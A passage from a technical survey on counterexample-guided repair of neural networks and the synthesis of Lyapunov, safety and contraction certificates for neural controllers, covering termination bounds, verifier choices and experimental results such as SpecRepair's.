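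Counterexample-guided repair can be made to terminate by searching for the best solution indirectly. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011) sets a target for the objective J and looks for either a solution that satisfies every constraint and meets the target, or a proof that none exists. It then narrows the range of possible targets by repeated halving. Under mild assumptions, this takes finitely many rounds.

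Another way to guarantee termination is to make the search space finite. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the possible states of a machine into finitely many cells and take one action in each. Their repair procedure changes the action in selected cells and leaves the others unchanged. They prove that it terminates, although it may return "unknown". It is also complete if it searches the available actions exhaustively, but only relative to the approximate model of the machine that their verifier uses.

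A correct network may exist even if this loop does not find it. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies how hard such existence questions are. A repair exists if some choice of parameters gives allowed outputs on every input. When both the parameters and the inputs are real numbers, the question involves products of unknowns, because weights multiply the signals that pass through the network. Wurm places it at the second level of a hierarchy of problems about real numbers, which makes it harder in general than checking a finished network. For ReLU networks and specifications made of linear inequalities, the question is still decidable, because an algorithm can in principle decide any statement of this form about real numbers. A loop that never stops is therefore a failure of this particular method, although the general algorithm would be hopelessly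 slow on problems of realistic size.

### Worst and arbitrary counterexamples

Most verifiers for neural networks are of the early-exit kind, because proving that a counterexample is the worst one takes extra work. Boetius and colleagues show that this can cost the loop more than termination. Their model is about as simple as a model can be:

net_θ(x) = θ − x for x from 0 to 1.

The output must never be negative, and J is |θ|. The only sensible answer is θ = 1.

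The loop starts with θ = 0, for which every positive x is a counterexample. Suppose that in round N the verifier returns

x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

The first counterexample is 1/6, so the learner raises θ to 1/6, the smallest value that handles it. The next counterexamples are 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3. Each is genuine because it is larger than the current θ, and the learner raises θ to match it. The counterexamples approach 1/2 but stay below it, so θ does too. Even the limit, θ = 1/2, fails on every x above 1/2.

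An optimal verifier returns x = 1 in the first round. The learner sets θ = 1, and the loop stops after one repair.

The theorem for linear models therefore depends on the verifier as much as on the model. The model here is linear and its inputs form a box with two corners, but the early-exit verifier never returns a corner. A verifier can avoid this problem without finding the worst input. *Solving convex programs with infinitely many linear constraints* describes a method that accepts any input with a large enough violation and reaches any desired accuracy in finitely many rounds. The violations in the stream above are 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, so a verifier with a fixed minimum violation would soon reject these inputs and have to search for others.

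### A bound from packing balls

Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the loop stops after a bounded number of rounds if one accepts a small violation. Let g(θ, x) stand for f(net_θ(x)), so that a negative g is a violation. Their proof makes four assumptions:

- All candidates lie in a ball of radius R, in a space with one dimension for each of the n parameters.
- There is a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that moving θ by a distance δ changes g by at most Gδ, whatever the input.
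- The verifier returns the worst counterexample, and the loop stops once the worst violation is at most a tolerance V.
- The learner is consistent.

Suppose the loop has not yet stopped. Candidate θₖ violated the specification by more than V at some input xₖ, so g(θₖ, xₖ) < −V. Any later candidate θⱼ must satisfy the specification at that stored input, so g(θⱼ, xₖ) ≥ 0. The two values of g therefore differ by more than V. Since g changes by at most G per unit of distance between candidates, θₖ and θⱼ must be more than V/G apart.

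This holds for every pair of failed candidates. Put a ball of radius V/(2G) around each of them. No two of these balls overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius R + V/(2G). The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the number K of failed candidates satisfies

K × (V/(2G))ⁿ ≤ (R + V/(2G))ⁿ,

and hence

K ≤ (2RG/V + 1)ⁿ.

Mutapcic and Boyd give the bound as (RG/V + 1)ⁿ, which omits the factor of 2 because their proof draws balls of diameter V/G but calculates their volumes as if V/G were the radius. With one parameter, R = G = 1 and V = 0.5, their formula allows at most three candidates, yet the four candidates −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 are all more than 0.5 apart. Correcting the error does not affect their conclusion that the number of rounds is finite.

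The argument does not require g to be convex (bowl-shaped) in θ. Mutapcic and Boyd need convexity only so that the learner can solve its problem efficiently. The bound therefore applies to neural networks, provided the learner can find a network that handles all the stored counterexamples.

However, the bound is too large to usefully predict how many rounds it takes to repair a network. With a generous 2RG/V = 10 and n = 1,000 parameters, it is 11^1000, or about 10^1041 rounds, and each ACAS Xu network has more than 13,000 parameters.

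Actual loops need far fewer rounds than the bound. In one of Mutapcic and Boyd's tests, the loop chose signal weights for 40 antennas whose positions were uncertain. It had a very good design after ten rounds and reached a tolerance of 0.0001 after 20. The bound is loose because it assumes each counterexample rules out only a small ball around one failed candidate. A counterexample usually rules out much more. If g is linear in θ, for instance, it rules out everything on one side of a plane.

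The two-neuron network above shows the same difference on a small scale. Its candidates lie between 1 and 2, so R is 0.5, and G is 2. With V = 0.01, the bound allows 201 failed candidates, but the loop reaches the tolerance after seven repairs. It then returns θ = 1.0078, which is still slightly wrong.

### A margin in the learner

The same argument works for arbitrary counterexamples if the learner does slightly more than it has to. Suppose the learner requires g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ ε at every stored counterexample, for some fixed margin ε above 0, while the verifier goes on looking for inputs at which g is negative. A failed candidate θₖ has g(θₖ, xₖ) < 0, and every later candidate has g(θⱼ, xₖ) ≥ ε. They differ by more than ε at that input, so they are more than ε/G apart, and the loop makes at most

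(2RG/ε + 1)ⁿ

repairs. It does not matter whether xₖ was the worst counterexample or the first one that the verifier came across. The result is also better than with a tolerance, because the loop stops only when the verifier finds no violation at all.

In the example with θ − x, let ε be 0.1. After a counterexample x, the learner sets θ to x + 0.1, so the next counterexample must be more than 0.1 larger than the last. Since all counterexamples lie between 0 and 1, there can be at most ten. Suppose the verifier returns inputs from its old stream but skips those the model now handles. It returns 1/6, 3/10 and 9/22, after which θ is about 0.51 and the stream contains no more counterexamples. A verifier must return a counterexample whenever one exists, so it must then return an input above θ. If it returns 1, the learner sets θ to 1.1 and the loop stops after four repairs.

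The margin also makes the two-neuron loop terminate. With ε = 0.1, its candidates are 2, 1.45, 1.175, 1.0375 and 0.96875, and the last is correct. The margin makes the change slightly larger than necessary, since θ = 1 would have been enough.

This argument assumes that the specification is realisable with the margin, meaning that some network in the bounded search space achieves g ≥ ε on every input. If θ in the first example could not exceed 1, then θ = 1 would still be correct, but no permitted value would give a margin of 0.1 at x = 1. Once that input was in the store, the learner would have no candidate left, and the loop would fail although a correct model exists. A smaller margin makes this less likely but raises the bound on the number of repairs.

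The learner must also satisfy a stronger form of consistency than before, achieving the full margin at every stored counterexample in every round. Adding ε to a training loss does not guarantee that margin, because training may stop before the network achieves it.

### Consistency by penalties

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, describe a practical learner that tries to be consistent. It trains the network on its original data and adds a penalty for each stored counterexample that the network still gets wrong. The quantity it minimises is

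loss(θ) + Σᵢ μᵢ × max(0, −f(net_θ(xᵢ))).

All the weights μᵢ start at 1. After a period of training, SpecRepair checks each stored counterexample, doubles the weight of those that still fail, and trains again. It resumes searching for new counterexamples only when every stored one passes. The learner is therefore consistent with the stored counterexamples whenever it finishes, but it may never finish, because doubling a weight increases the penalty for a failure without guaranteeing that gradient descent will remove it.

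SpecRepair searches for counterexamples in two stages. A falsifier first uses a general-purpose optimiser to look for the lowest value of f. SpecRepair calls a verifier, which is much slower, only if the falsifier finds no violation. If the verifier finds one, the loop continues. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that searching for the worst violation, rather than stopping at the first, led to more successful repairs.

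SpecRepair solved 28 of 36 repair problems from ACAS Xu, with a limit of three hours for each. It ran out of time on six, and in the other two the verifier could not determine whether the repaired network was correct. A rival method, nRepair, solved 29, but its repaired networks typically agreed with the originals on 87.6 per cent of inputs, compared with 99.5 per cent for SpecRepair. For two image classifiers, the repair had to keep the answer for an image the same when each pixel changed slightly. SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 cases for handwritten digits and in 88 of 100 for small colour photographs.

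In one successful ACAS Xu repair, the verifier proved that the repaired network satisfies the property, but the network gives the same advice as the original on only 14.5 per cent of inputs. Its scores differ from the original scores by an average of 0.15, less than for some repaired networks that kept 99 per cent agreement. Presumably the original scores for different pieces of advice were so close that small changes reordered them. The property concerns only distant, slow aircraft, so it does not rule out these changes in advice.

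### Fewer rounds or less time

Boetius and colleagues used SpecRepair's learner to find out how much the choice of counterexample matters in practice. They adapted one verifier so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue to the worst, and ran both versions on four kinds of network:

- The 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate the property about distant aircraft.
- A small image classifier for handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, in 50 separate repairs. Each repair had to protect 25 images against small changes to their pixels.
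- A network called CollisionDetection, which predicts whether two moving particles will collide, in 100 repairs.
- Fifty small networks from database indexes. An index of this kind predicts where a key stands in a sorted list, and the network's task is to pick the right block of the list.

On the ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, repair usually took fewer rounds with the optimal verifier, as the theory suggests. But each round took longer, and repair with the early-exit verifier usually finished first and succeeded more often within the three-hour limit.

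| Networks | Repaired with optimal verifier | Repaired with early-exit verifier |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82.5% | 100% |
| MNIST | 96% | 100% |
| CollisionDetection | 90% | 90% |
| Database indexes | 92% | 92% |

For MNIST, Boetius and colleagues also tried a falsifier that starts from ten random points and follows the gradient towards larger violations. It found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier, and some of them violated the specification more severely, which sometimes reduced the number of repair rounds. They called the verifier only when the falsifier found no more counterexamples. This combination was the fastest method in 70 per cent of the MNIST repairs, while the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26 per cent.

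On ACAS Xu, the same falsifier generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks had some. A loop that used only this falsifier would have stopped in the first round and returned the faulty network unchanged.

### Linear models, where the optimum is known

For the linear models in the second stage of the database indexes, one can tell whether a failed repair was due to the learner. Each model has a single input, the key, and the specification requires its predictions to be within a certain number of positions of the correct one for all keys in a given interval. A linear model's worst violation occurs at an end of the interval, so only the two ends need to be constrained. A standard solver can take these constraints at the start, without a search for counterexamples, and either find the best model that satisfies them or prove that none exists.

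Boetius and colleagues ran this method on 100 models. When predictions had to be within 100 positions, 72 per cent of the models were correct after repair, including those that were already correct. SpecRepair achieved 58 per cent, and Ouroboros, an earlier counterexample-guided method, 30 per cent. With a looser limit of 150 positions, the figures were 97, 94 and 77 per cent.

The solver is exact, apart from a margin of 0.01 that guards against rounding errors. So the 28 per cent of models that it could not repair under the stricter limit have no repair with that margin, and no learner could have done much better. SpecRepair failed on about 14 more in every 100 models, even though a correct setting existed for them. Some of the failures are due to the limit on repair steps, which Boetius and colleagues set at two for SpecRepair and five for Ouroboros. Another limitation of Ouroboros is that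 it adds the counterexamples to the training data and refits the model by least squares, so it is not a consistent learner.

### Why practice is kinder than the theorem

Repair with an early-exit verifier is not guaranteed to terminate, even for a linear model with one parameter, yet Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of an endless loop. Every failed repair either ran out of time or failed because the learner could not remove the counterexamples it already had. None took unusually many rounds. The researchers leave the explanation to future work, but the proofs suggest some reasons.

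The verifier in the example with θ − x selects counterexamples that are only slightly above the current θ and never above 1/2. An actual early-exit verifier returns the first counterexample it finds. It would have to miss the upper half of the interval in every round to produce the same result, and a single counterexample near 1 would end the slow increase in θ almost at once.

The learner in the proof moves θ exactly as far as the counterexample requires, whereas actual learners train by gradient steps and tend to overshoot. SpecRepair's learner also has a margin, which Boetius and colleagues set to 0.0001 in their experiments. In the example with θ − x, that margin guarantees that the loop ends after at most 10,000 repairs, but it can't explain why actual loops stop after so few rounds. The verifier's choice of counterexamples and the size of the training steps probably matter more.

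A loop with an early-exit verifier can still take a long time. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) trained small networks to rate how suitable various household tasks are for a robot in a given situation. One property requires mopping the floor to be rated the least suitable task when a child is within 0.6 metres. In each round, the verifier returned up to 50 counterexamples. For each one, they computed the smallest correction to the output that satisfies the property, then added the corrected example and some similar ones to the training data. They then trained a new network from scratch on the expanded data.

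All 30 runs ended with a verified network, but the number of rounds varied from 2 to 136. The longest run took more than 14 hours, and its final network had more than twice the error of its first on ordinary test data. The same property needed 11 rounds with a learning rate ten times as high, and nine with a learning rate a hundred times as high. The specification and network size were the same in each case, so they cannot explain the difference.

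Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that their loop may run forever, but argue that it terminates with high probability because a finite number of random examples is enough to learn the task. Learning in this sense guarantees only a low error rate on random inputs. As the example of thresholds between 0 and 1 showed, a learner can reach a low error rate and still face counterexamples forever.

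## Stability certificates for neural controllers

A controller is stable if it brings a machine back to its target state after a disturbance. Engineers usually prove this with a certificate, a separate function of the machine's state that must meet certain conditions. The repair loop changes the certificate, and sometimes the controller too. A counterexample is a state at which the certificate violates its conditions. The controller may still work well at that state, because the fault can be in the certificate alone.

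### A function that can only fall

Suppose a controller holds a drone at a fixed height, and x is the drone's distance above that height in metres, negative if it is below. With the controller running, x changes at −x + x³ metres per second. The drone sinks back at 0.375 metres per second if it is half a metre too high, but climbs away at 6 metres per second if it is two metres too high.

Take V(x) = x². The chain rule gives the rate at which V changes as the drone moves:

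2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

This is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1, except at x = 0. If a drone starts 0.9 metres too high, V therefore keeps falling, so the drone can never move further away and can settle only at 0. This argument covers every starting height in the range, whereas a simulation covers one.

V is a *Lyapunov function*, which means that in some region it is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, where it is 0, and it decreases along every motion in that region. The equilibrium is the state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. The states from which the system returns to the equilibrium form the *region of attraction*, which here is all x between −1 and 1. No general method produces a Lyapunov function for systems with several interacting variables, so people search for one with a loop.

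### Three rounds of training

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network as V. In one of its test systems, x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y. Since y decays on its own, the system always returns to the origin, but x can grow a great deal first, while y is above 1. The task is to find a V that is positive and falling everywhere in a disc of radius 100 except at the origin.

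Their network has two neurons that square their inputs, so that

V(x, y) = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)².

The learner adjusts the four weights by gradient descent until V is positive and falling at a set of random points in the disc. The verifier is an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving from purely logical formulas to formulas about real numbers. It searches for a point where V is not positive or not falling.

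In the first round, the candidate passed at all the random points, but the solver found a point where V did not fall. The learner added that point to its store and retrained. The second candidate passed at that point but failed at a different one. After the third round of training, the solver proved that there were no counterexamples left.

Algebra shows that the learner had to find a V that gives y far more weight than x, so that the fall in y outweighs the rise in x. The function x² + y² fails because it rises at a rate of 192 at x = 10, y = 2, whereas x² + 2,500y² falls everywhere in the disc except at the origin. This does not guarantee that every motion starting in the disc stays there. The guarantee holds only for motions that start in a set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the disc. For this V, the largest such set reaches 100 in the x direction but only 2 in the y direction.

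Abate and colleagues do not claim that the loop always stops. They limited it to 100 rounds and each verification to 30 seconds. With two neurons, the loop took 0.06 seconds on a disc of radius 10 and 48 seconds on one of radius 200. At radius 500 it ran out of time, even though the specification was realisable, since two neurons can represent the valid certificate x² + 62,500y². With 50 neurons it succeeded in 12 seconds.

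They also noticed that adding one or two counterexamples at a time often led to long runs of new ones close to the old, because the network was fitting each point separately. They therefore add 20 random points from the neighbourhood of every counterexample, which helps in practice but does not guarantee termination.

### A family of certificates with a proof

Termination can be proved if the learner chooses from a simpler family. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, keep the controller as a fixed ReLU network and restrict the certificate to quadratic functions. With two state variables, these have the form

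V(x) = p₁x₁² + 2p₂x₁x₂ + p₃x₂²,

so the learner has only three numbers to choose. Time advances in steps, and V must be lower after each step than before it.

For any particular state, this condition is linear in p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the controller takes the machine from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), for instance, the condition is

0.25p₁ + p₂ + p₃ < p₁.

Each counterexample defines a plane in the three-dimensional space of candidates, and every valid certificate lies on one side of it. The counterexample rules out every candidate on the other side, including the one it refuted. The remaining candidates always form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set.

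A cut may remove very little if the refuted candidate was near the edge of the remaining set, so the learner should propose a candidate from the middle. If it proposes the centre of gravity, a classical theorem of geometry guarantees that any plane through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so every counterexample removes at least 37 per cent of the remaining candidates.

Now suppose that the valid certificates include a ball of radius ε. No cut ever touches it, so the remaining volume cannot shrink below that of the ball. If all candidates lie in a ball of radius R and have d parameters, the number K of counterexamples satisfies

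K ≤ d × ln(R/ε) / 0.46.

For two state variables, the number of parameters d is 3, and Chen and colleagues' scaling gives R ≈ 0.71. With ε = 0.01, the loop stops after at most 27 counterexamples. The number of parameters multiplies this bound, whereas it was an exponent in the packing bound for general repair.

Centres of gravity are hard to compute, so Chen and colleagues use the *analytic centre*, the point that maximises the product of its distances, suitably measured, from all the cuts and the outer boundary. A cut through this point is not guaranteed to remove any fixed share of the remaining region, so their proof, which relies on earlier work in optimisation, tracks the sum of the negative logarithms of those distances. Because a ball of radius ε survives, some point is at least ε from every cut, which keeps the sum after k cuts below roughly k log(1/ε). But cuts through successive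 centres crowd together, which pushes the sum above roughly (k/2) log(k/n³), where n is the number of state variables. Both bounds can hold only while k is at most about n³/ε², so the loop stops within a constant multiple of that number of cuts.

Neither argument depends on finding the worst counterexample. The one-parameter repair loop crept towards 1/2 because its learner always moved to the edge of the permitted values. With the same verifier, a learner that picked the middle of the values still permitted would have finished almost immediately.

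In one test, a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons controlled a two-variable system. The loop found a quadratic certificate after ten rounds and about ten seconds of solver time.

### When no candidate remains

If the cuts eventually leave no quadratic function that satisfies all the stored conditions, the stored states prove that no quadratic certificate exists for the chosen region. A loop with a gradient-trained learner provides no such proof, because training may fail to find a function that fits the stored states even when one exists.

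A controller may still be stable when no candidate certificate remains. In the same test, Chen and colleagues' quadratic certificates worked only after they had shrunk the region to 89 per cent of its original width. For the full region they used a richer family, in which V also depends on the state one step ahead, and found a certificate after five rounds. If no valid certificate exists, Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that the cuts will exhaust the candidates in finite time, because the bound on the number of rounds assumes a ball of valid certificates.

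Almost all of this depends on the certificate being linear in its parameters, which a neural network is not. In Abate and colleagues' two-neuron network, changing the sign of all four weights leaves V unchanged, so reversing the signs in a valid setting gives another valid setting. Halfway between the two, all the weights are 0, so V is 0 everywhere and is not a certificate. The valid settings therefore do not form a convex set, a counterexample does not remove everything on one side of a plane, and the middle of the remaining settings can be a poor place to look for the next candidate.

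Yet every V that this network can represent is quadratic, and cutting planes can be used to search over the coefficients of a quadratic. The guarantee is lost because the learner searches over the network's weights instead. Larger networks usually cannot be rewritten in such a convenient form. One can freeze the hidden layers and train only the output weights, in which V is linear, but V is then limited to linear combinations of the functions that the frozen neurons compute.

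### False alarms at the equilibrium

At the equilibrium the system does not move, so V does not change and the decrease condition holds only with equality. Near the equilibrium, the condition holds by a very small margin. For the drone, V falls at a rate of about 2x², which is 2 × 10⁻⁸ when x is a tenth of a millimetre.

Many solvers cannot resolve such differences. The solver dReal, which many of these loops use, is reliable when it reports no violation, but it may report one when the condition holds by less than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one millionth, every drone position within 0.7 millimetres of the target could appear as a counterexample. The learner cannot repair these points because they already satisfy the condition. Multiplying V by 1,000 makes it fall 1,000 times as fast, but this only shrinks the radius of the affected zone to about 0.02 millimetres.

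A verifier that computes bounds over boxes has the same problem for a different reason. In the drone example, suppose the verifier bounds the two terms of −2x² + 2x⁴ separately over the box from 0 to b. The first term is at most 0 and the second is at most 2b⁴, so the upper bound on their sum is positive. Splitting the box makes b smaller, but one box always contains the equilibrium, and the bound on that box stays positive.

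This also undermines the termination proof for learners with a margin. No certificate has a margin over the whole region, because no V can keep falling at any fixed positive rate, such as 0.01, at points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

The usual remedy is to leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the check. The certificate then proves that the machine gets close to the equilibrium and stays close, but not that it settles there. How close depends on the size of the excluded neighbourhood. *Hyperlyve* reports a size of about 0.1 for one leading method (after rescaling), about 0.01 and 0.0001 for two others, and 0.000001 for its own method.

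If the excluded region is a box, V may rise inside it, and the machine may leave it again. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, instead exclude a set of the form V ≤ c₁. Since V decreases on the boundary of that set, a machine that enters it cannot leave.

Chen and colleagues cover the hole with a separate proof. Their system is exactly linear near the equilibrium, and a linear system that advances in steps is stable if all its eigenvalues have size below 1. In their test, the eigenvalues had size 0.54. This gives full stability, but it requires that the system be exactly linear near the equilibrium or that its departure from linear be bounded. The hole also cannot be too small. In the test's final check, the worst state lay on the edge of the hole, where V fell by only 0.0000007.

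Another option is to tolerate a small rise in V. In their tutorial on the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues give an example in which V after one step must be at most 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.000001. Repeated steps bring V down towards 0.00001, below which the condition no longer guarantees a decrease.

Abate and colleagues avoid the problem by using a solver that reasons exactly about polynomials. They need no hole, get no false counterexamples, and prove that the system settles at the equilibrium. However, both the system and the network must be polynomial, and the solver slows down as they grow.

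### Where training starts

If the loop trains the controller and the certificate together, success can depend on how they are initialized. A poor initial controller may have no certificate, in which case changing V alone cannot remove the counterexamples. The learner can also remove counterexamples by shrinking the region V is meant to certify, until it covers almost nothing.

The first stage of Li and colleagues' two-stage method finds a good starting point without searching for counterexamples. It trains the controller and V on a mixture of states inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. From time to time, it simulates the controller and enlarges the training box to include the farthest states that successful runs pass through. Purely random states would not provide this mixture. For a cart that balances a pole, for example, the final region of attraction filled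 less than one per cent of the training box.

The second stage is a repair loop in which a gradient-based falsifier searches for states where V does not decrease, and the learner trains on them. The learner can store only a limited number of counterexamples, so it may lose old ones and is not consistent.

To see which parts matter, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the success rates for the cart and pole:

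| Training | Simulated runs all return | Falsifier finds nothing | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair loop only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, random training states | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The repair loop alone failed even the weakest check. Li and colleagues explain that without a good starting point, the learner cannot easily eliminate counterexamples, so they pile up during training, but the table records only success or failure, not the number of counterexamples. The results for a six-variable drone were the same, except that the verifier could not complete a full proof. The first stage alone produced controllers that worked in every simulation, so the repair loop's contribution was a certificate for which a search found no violations.

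Even after repair, small violations often remain near the edges of the region. The verifier then adjusts the region to exclude them. This is sound, but it lets the loop succeed by proving a slightly weaker claim instead of fixing the system.

### More counterexamples per round

Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, the verifier in *Hyperlyve* can list all the flat-sided regions of the state space in which V is linear. V is lowest at a corner of each region, so checking the corners establishes that V is positive. The slope of V is constant within each region, so to check that V falls, the verifier only has to bound the motion of the system and not the network as well.

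The method can therefore return a counterexample from every region that contains one. Early in the training of a certificate for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds. Two leading verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN and one other, stopped at the first counterexample, after about two seconds. The method's advantage is larger when few violations are left. For a nearly finished certificate of a two-joint robot arm, it found the only counterexample in 13 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN took 53 minutes and the other verifier stopped after an hour without finding it.

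Across five test systems, the verifier found between 5 and 545 counterexamples in an early round and one or two in a late round. A falling count is more informative than a log of single failures, but it does not guarantee that the training loop terminates, and *Hyperlyve* contains no proof that it does. The verifier is complete only if it may split regions without limit, and its running time has no finite worst-case bound. On average, successful runs of the whole loop took 77 seconds for a ten-variable epidemic model and 53 minutes for the robot arm.

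Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, also collect counterexamples by region, but for certificates of safety rather than stability. Every state in the set where their V ≤ 0 must be safe, and the controller must never take the machine out of that set.

As in SpecRepair, the standard loop runs its slow verifier only when a falsifier, here a gradient attack, finds no violations. The attack stays close to its starting points and can miss violations elsewhere, so the loop may run the verifier too early. Clement and colleagues instead train randomised decision trees on sampled states to predict where violations occur. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the learner trains on violations from boxes that, with high confidence, cover most of the volume where violations occur. The exact verifier still makes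 the final check.

The results below for the two methods are averages over three runs with a 150-minute limit. Coverage is the share of truly safe starting states that the certificate includes.

| Task | Gradient attack: minutes | Coverage | Boxes: minutes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 97% | 2 | 97% |
| Unicycle | 97 | 94% | 21 | 95% |
| Model racing car | over 150 | none | 29 | 62% |
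| Cart and pole | 139 | 46% | 33 | 45% |
| Robot arm | 133 | 49% | 29 | 70% |

The boxes matter as well as the number of points. On the robot arm, a learner that drew states at random from the whole space had no verified certificate after 5,000 training iterations, while the one that used boxes needed about 2,100. The boxes helped less on the cart and pole, where the violating region is curved and rectangular boxes fit it badly. The exact ratios are uncertain because each method had only three runs, with large variation between them. The loop has a fixed limit on iterations rather than a termination proof.

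The certificates also depend on the model of the machine. Clement and colleagues verify them against a neural network that approximates the car's motion under a backup controller, and assume that the track keeps a constant width. In a more realistic simulator, the backup controller hit obstacles in four of five runs when it drove alone. There were no collisions when the certificate served as a filter, which let another controller drive and switched to the backup only when the next state would have left the certified set. The filter also braked when the car was already outside that set, a rule the certificate does not cover.

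### Training on bounds instead of points

*Certified training* learns directly from a verifier's bounds, which hold for every state in a box, whereas a counterexample gives information about only one state. As Li and colleagues point out in their tutorial, alpha-beta-CROWN computes its bounds with differentiable operations. A training program can therefore calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the bound, and can use the bound itself as the loss. Once training makes the bound negative on every box, the bounds prove that V decreases throughout the region.

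The bounds from this approach can be loose. In the drone example, if we again bound the two parts of −2x² + 2x⁴ separately, now treating all heights from 0.1 to 0.9 as one box, the first part is at most −0.02 and the second at most 1.31. This gives an upper bound of 1.29, although V falls at every point in the box, so the loss would penalise a correct certificate. On the smaller box from 0.85 to 0.9, the same calculation gives −0.13, which proves that V falls there. Certified training therefore has to split the region into many boxes, and each step takes more computation than training on points. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses tighter linear bounds, but they also become loose on large boxes.

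Li and colleagues compared the two-stage method with both approaches on six two-variable systems, with five runs on each. Yang and colleagues' counterexample-guided method produced a verified controller in 25 of the 30 runs, and Shi, Hsieh and Zhang's version of certified training did so in 21. Certified training gave larger regions of attraction than the counterexample-guided method on four of the six systems, by a factor of seven on one version of the pendulum, and smaller ones on the other two. The two-stage method succeeded in all 30 runs, with larger regions than either. The comparison is not exact, because the two-stage method treats time as continuous and the others do not. Still, a good start seems to have mattered more than the choice between counterexamples and bounds. Certified training has no termination proof either, because gradient descent can get stuck on bounds as easily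 as on counterexamples.

### Guarantees for most trajectories

For the largest systems, researchers settle for a statement about most trajectories. The hardest test of the two-stage method was a drone with 12 state variables. Long repair did not remove all the violations, and a stronger falsifier could often find some. Li and colleagues then simulated the drone from more than a million random starting states in the claimed region, and every run returned to the target. If the starting states are independent, this implies with 95 per cent confidence that at most about three in a million fail. The simulations are evidence about the controller and do not validate the certificate, which Li and colleagues knew to be imperfect.

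Data-driven synthesis applies similar reasoning to the certificate itself, and can use the same trajectories for training and testing. In that case, it records N random trajectories in advance and searches only those for counterexamples. In each round, the learner stores one trajectory that violates the certificate and retrains from a fixed starting point. A consistent learner, whose certificate always holds on every stored trajectory, needs at most N rounds by the counting proof for finitely many inputs. Gradient training may not be consistent, so the guarantee assumes that the loop stops with a certificate that holds on all N trajectories.

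If it stops with k trajectories in the store, the other N − k have served as a test, since they had no influence on the final certificate beyond not being chosen. For a fixed k, the probability of ending up with a certificate that fails on more than a share ε of all possible trajectories is at most

C(N, k) × (1 − ε)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k trajectories out of N. With 10,000 trajectories and 20 in the store, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that the certificate fails on at most 1.6 per cent of new ones, even after allowing for the fact that k was not known in advance. The fewer counterexamples the learner needed, the stronger the guarantee.

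This method needs no verifier and no equations for the machine, but its guarantee holds only for new trajectories whose starting states are drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If gusts of wind or an opponent tend to push the machine into the remaining 1.6 per cent, it may fail far more often.

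## A contraction-metric loop that stalls or diverges

A loop that searches for a certificate can fail because the learner never finds a valid one or because the verifier rejects a valid one. In November 2026, Preciado separated these failures by studying a single loop whose certificates are contraction metrics.

### A distance that always shrinks

A system is *contracting* if any two of its motions approach each other exponentially, wherever they start. Contraction compares motions with each other, so it doesn't require knowing in advance where they will end up, whereas a Lyapunov function usually measures progress towards a known equilibrium. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) explains why this suits machines that follow a moving target. If the target's path is a possible motion of the controlled system, every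 other motion converges to it.

Preciado's main test system has two variables, x₁, which changes at the rate −x₁, and x₂, which changes at the rate −x₂ + x₁². Both variables eventually settle at 0, but two trajectories can move apart first. Suppose both are near x₁ = 2 and one is ahead of the other by a tiny amount d in each variable. The gap in x₁ shrinks at a rate of d, but the gap in x₂ grows at a rate of 3d, so the squared distance between them, 2d², rises at a rate of 4d².

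The picture changes if the squared gap in x₁ counts twelve times as much as the squared gap in x₂. The weighted squared distance is 13d², and it falls at a rate of 18d². A *contraction metric* is a weighting of this kind under which every small gap shrinks at a required rate λ throughout a region. The weights form a matrix M(x), which may vary with the state x. To test it, one computes

C(x) = Ṁ(x) + A(x)ᵀM(x) + M(x)A(x) + 2λM(x),

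where A(x) describes how a small gap at x changes and Ṁ(x) is the rate at which M changes along the motion. Let h(x) be the largest eigenvalue of C(x). It is positive if some gap at x shrinks too slowly, so M is valid if h(x) ≤ 0 at every state in the region.

Preciado required a contraction rate of 0.4 on the square where both variables lie between −2 and 2. After the experiments, he showed by algebra that the constant weights 12 and 1 are valid there. The system therefore didn't need a learned metric, but it is a useful test because a solution is known to exist.

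### The grid oracle

Preciado's oracle evaluates h at the points of a grid and uses a Lipschitz bound for the states in between. Suppose h changes by at most L per unit of distance and every state lies within τ of a grid point. The oracle accepts the metric if

h(xᵢ) ≤ −Lτ at every grid point xᵢ.

h can rise by at most Lτ between a grid point and any nearby state, so it stays at or below 0 everywhere. Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) proposed the same test for neural contraction metrics in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*.

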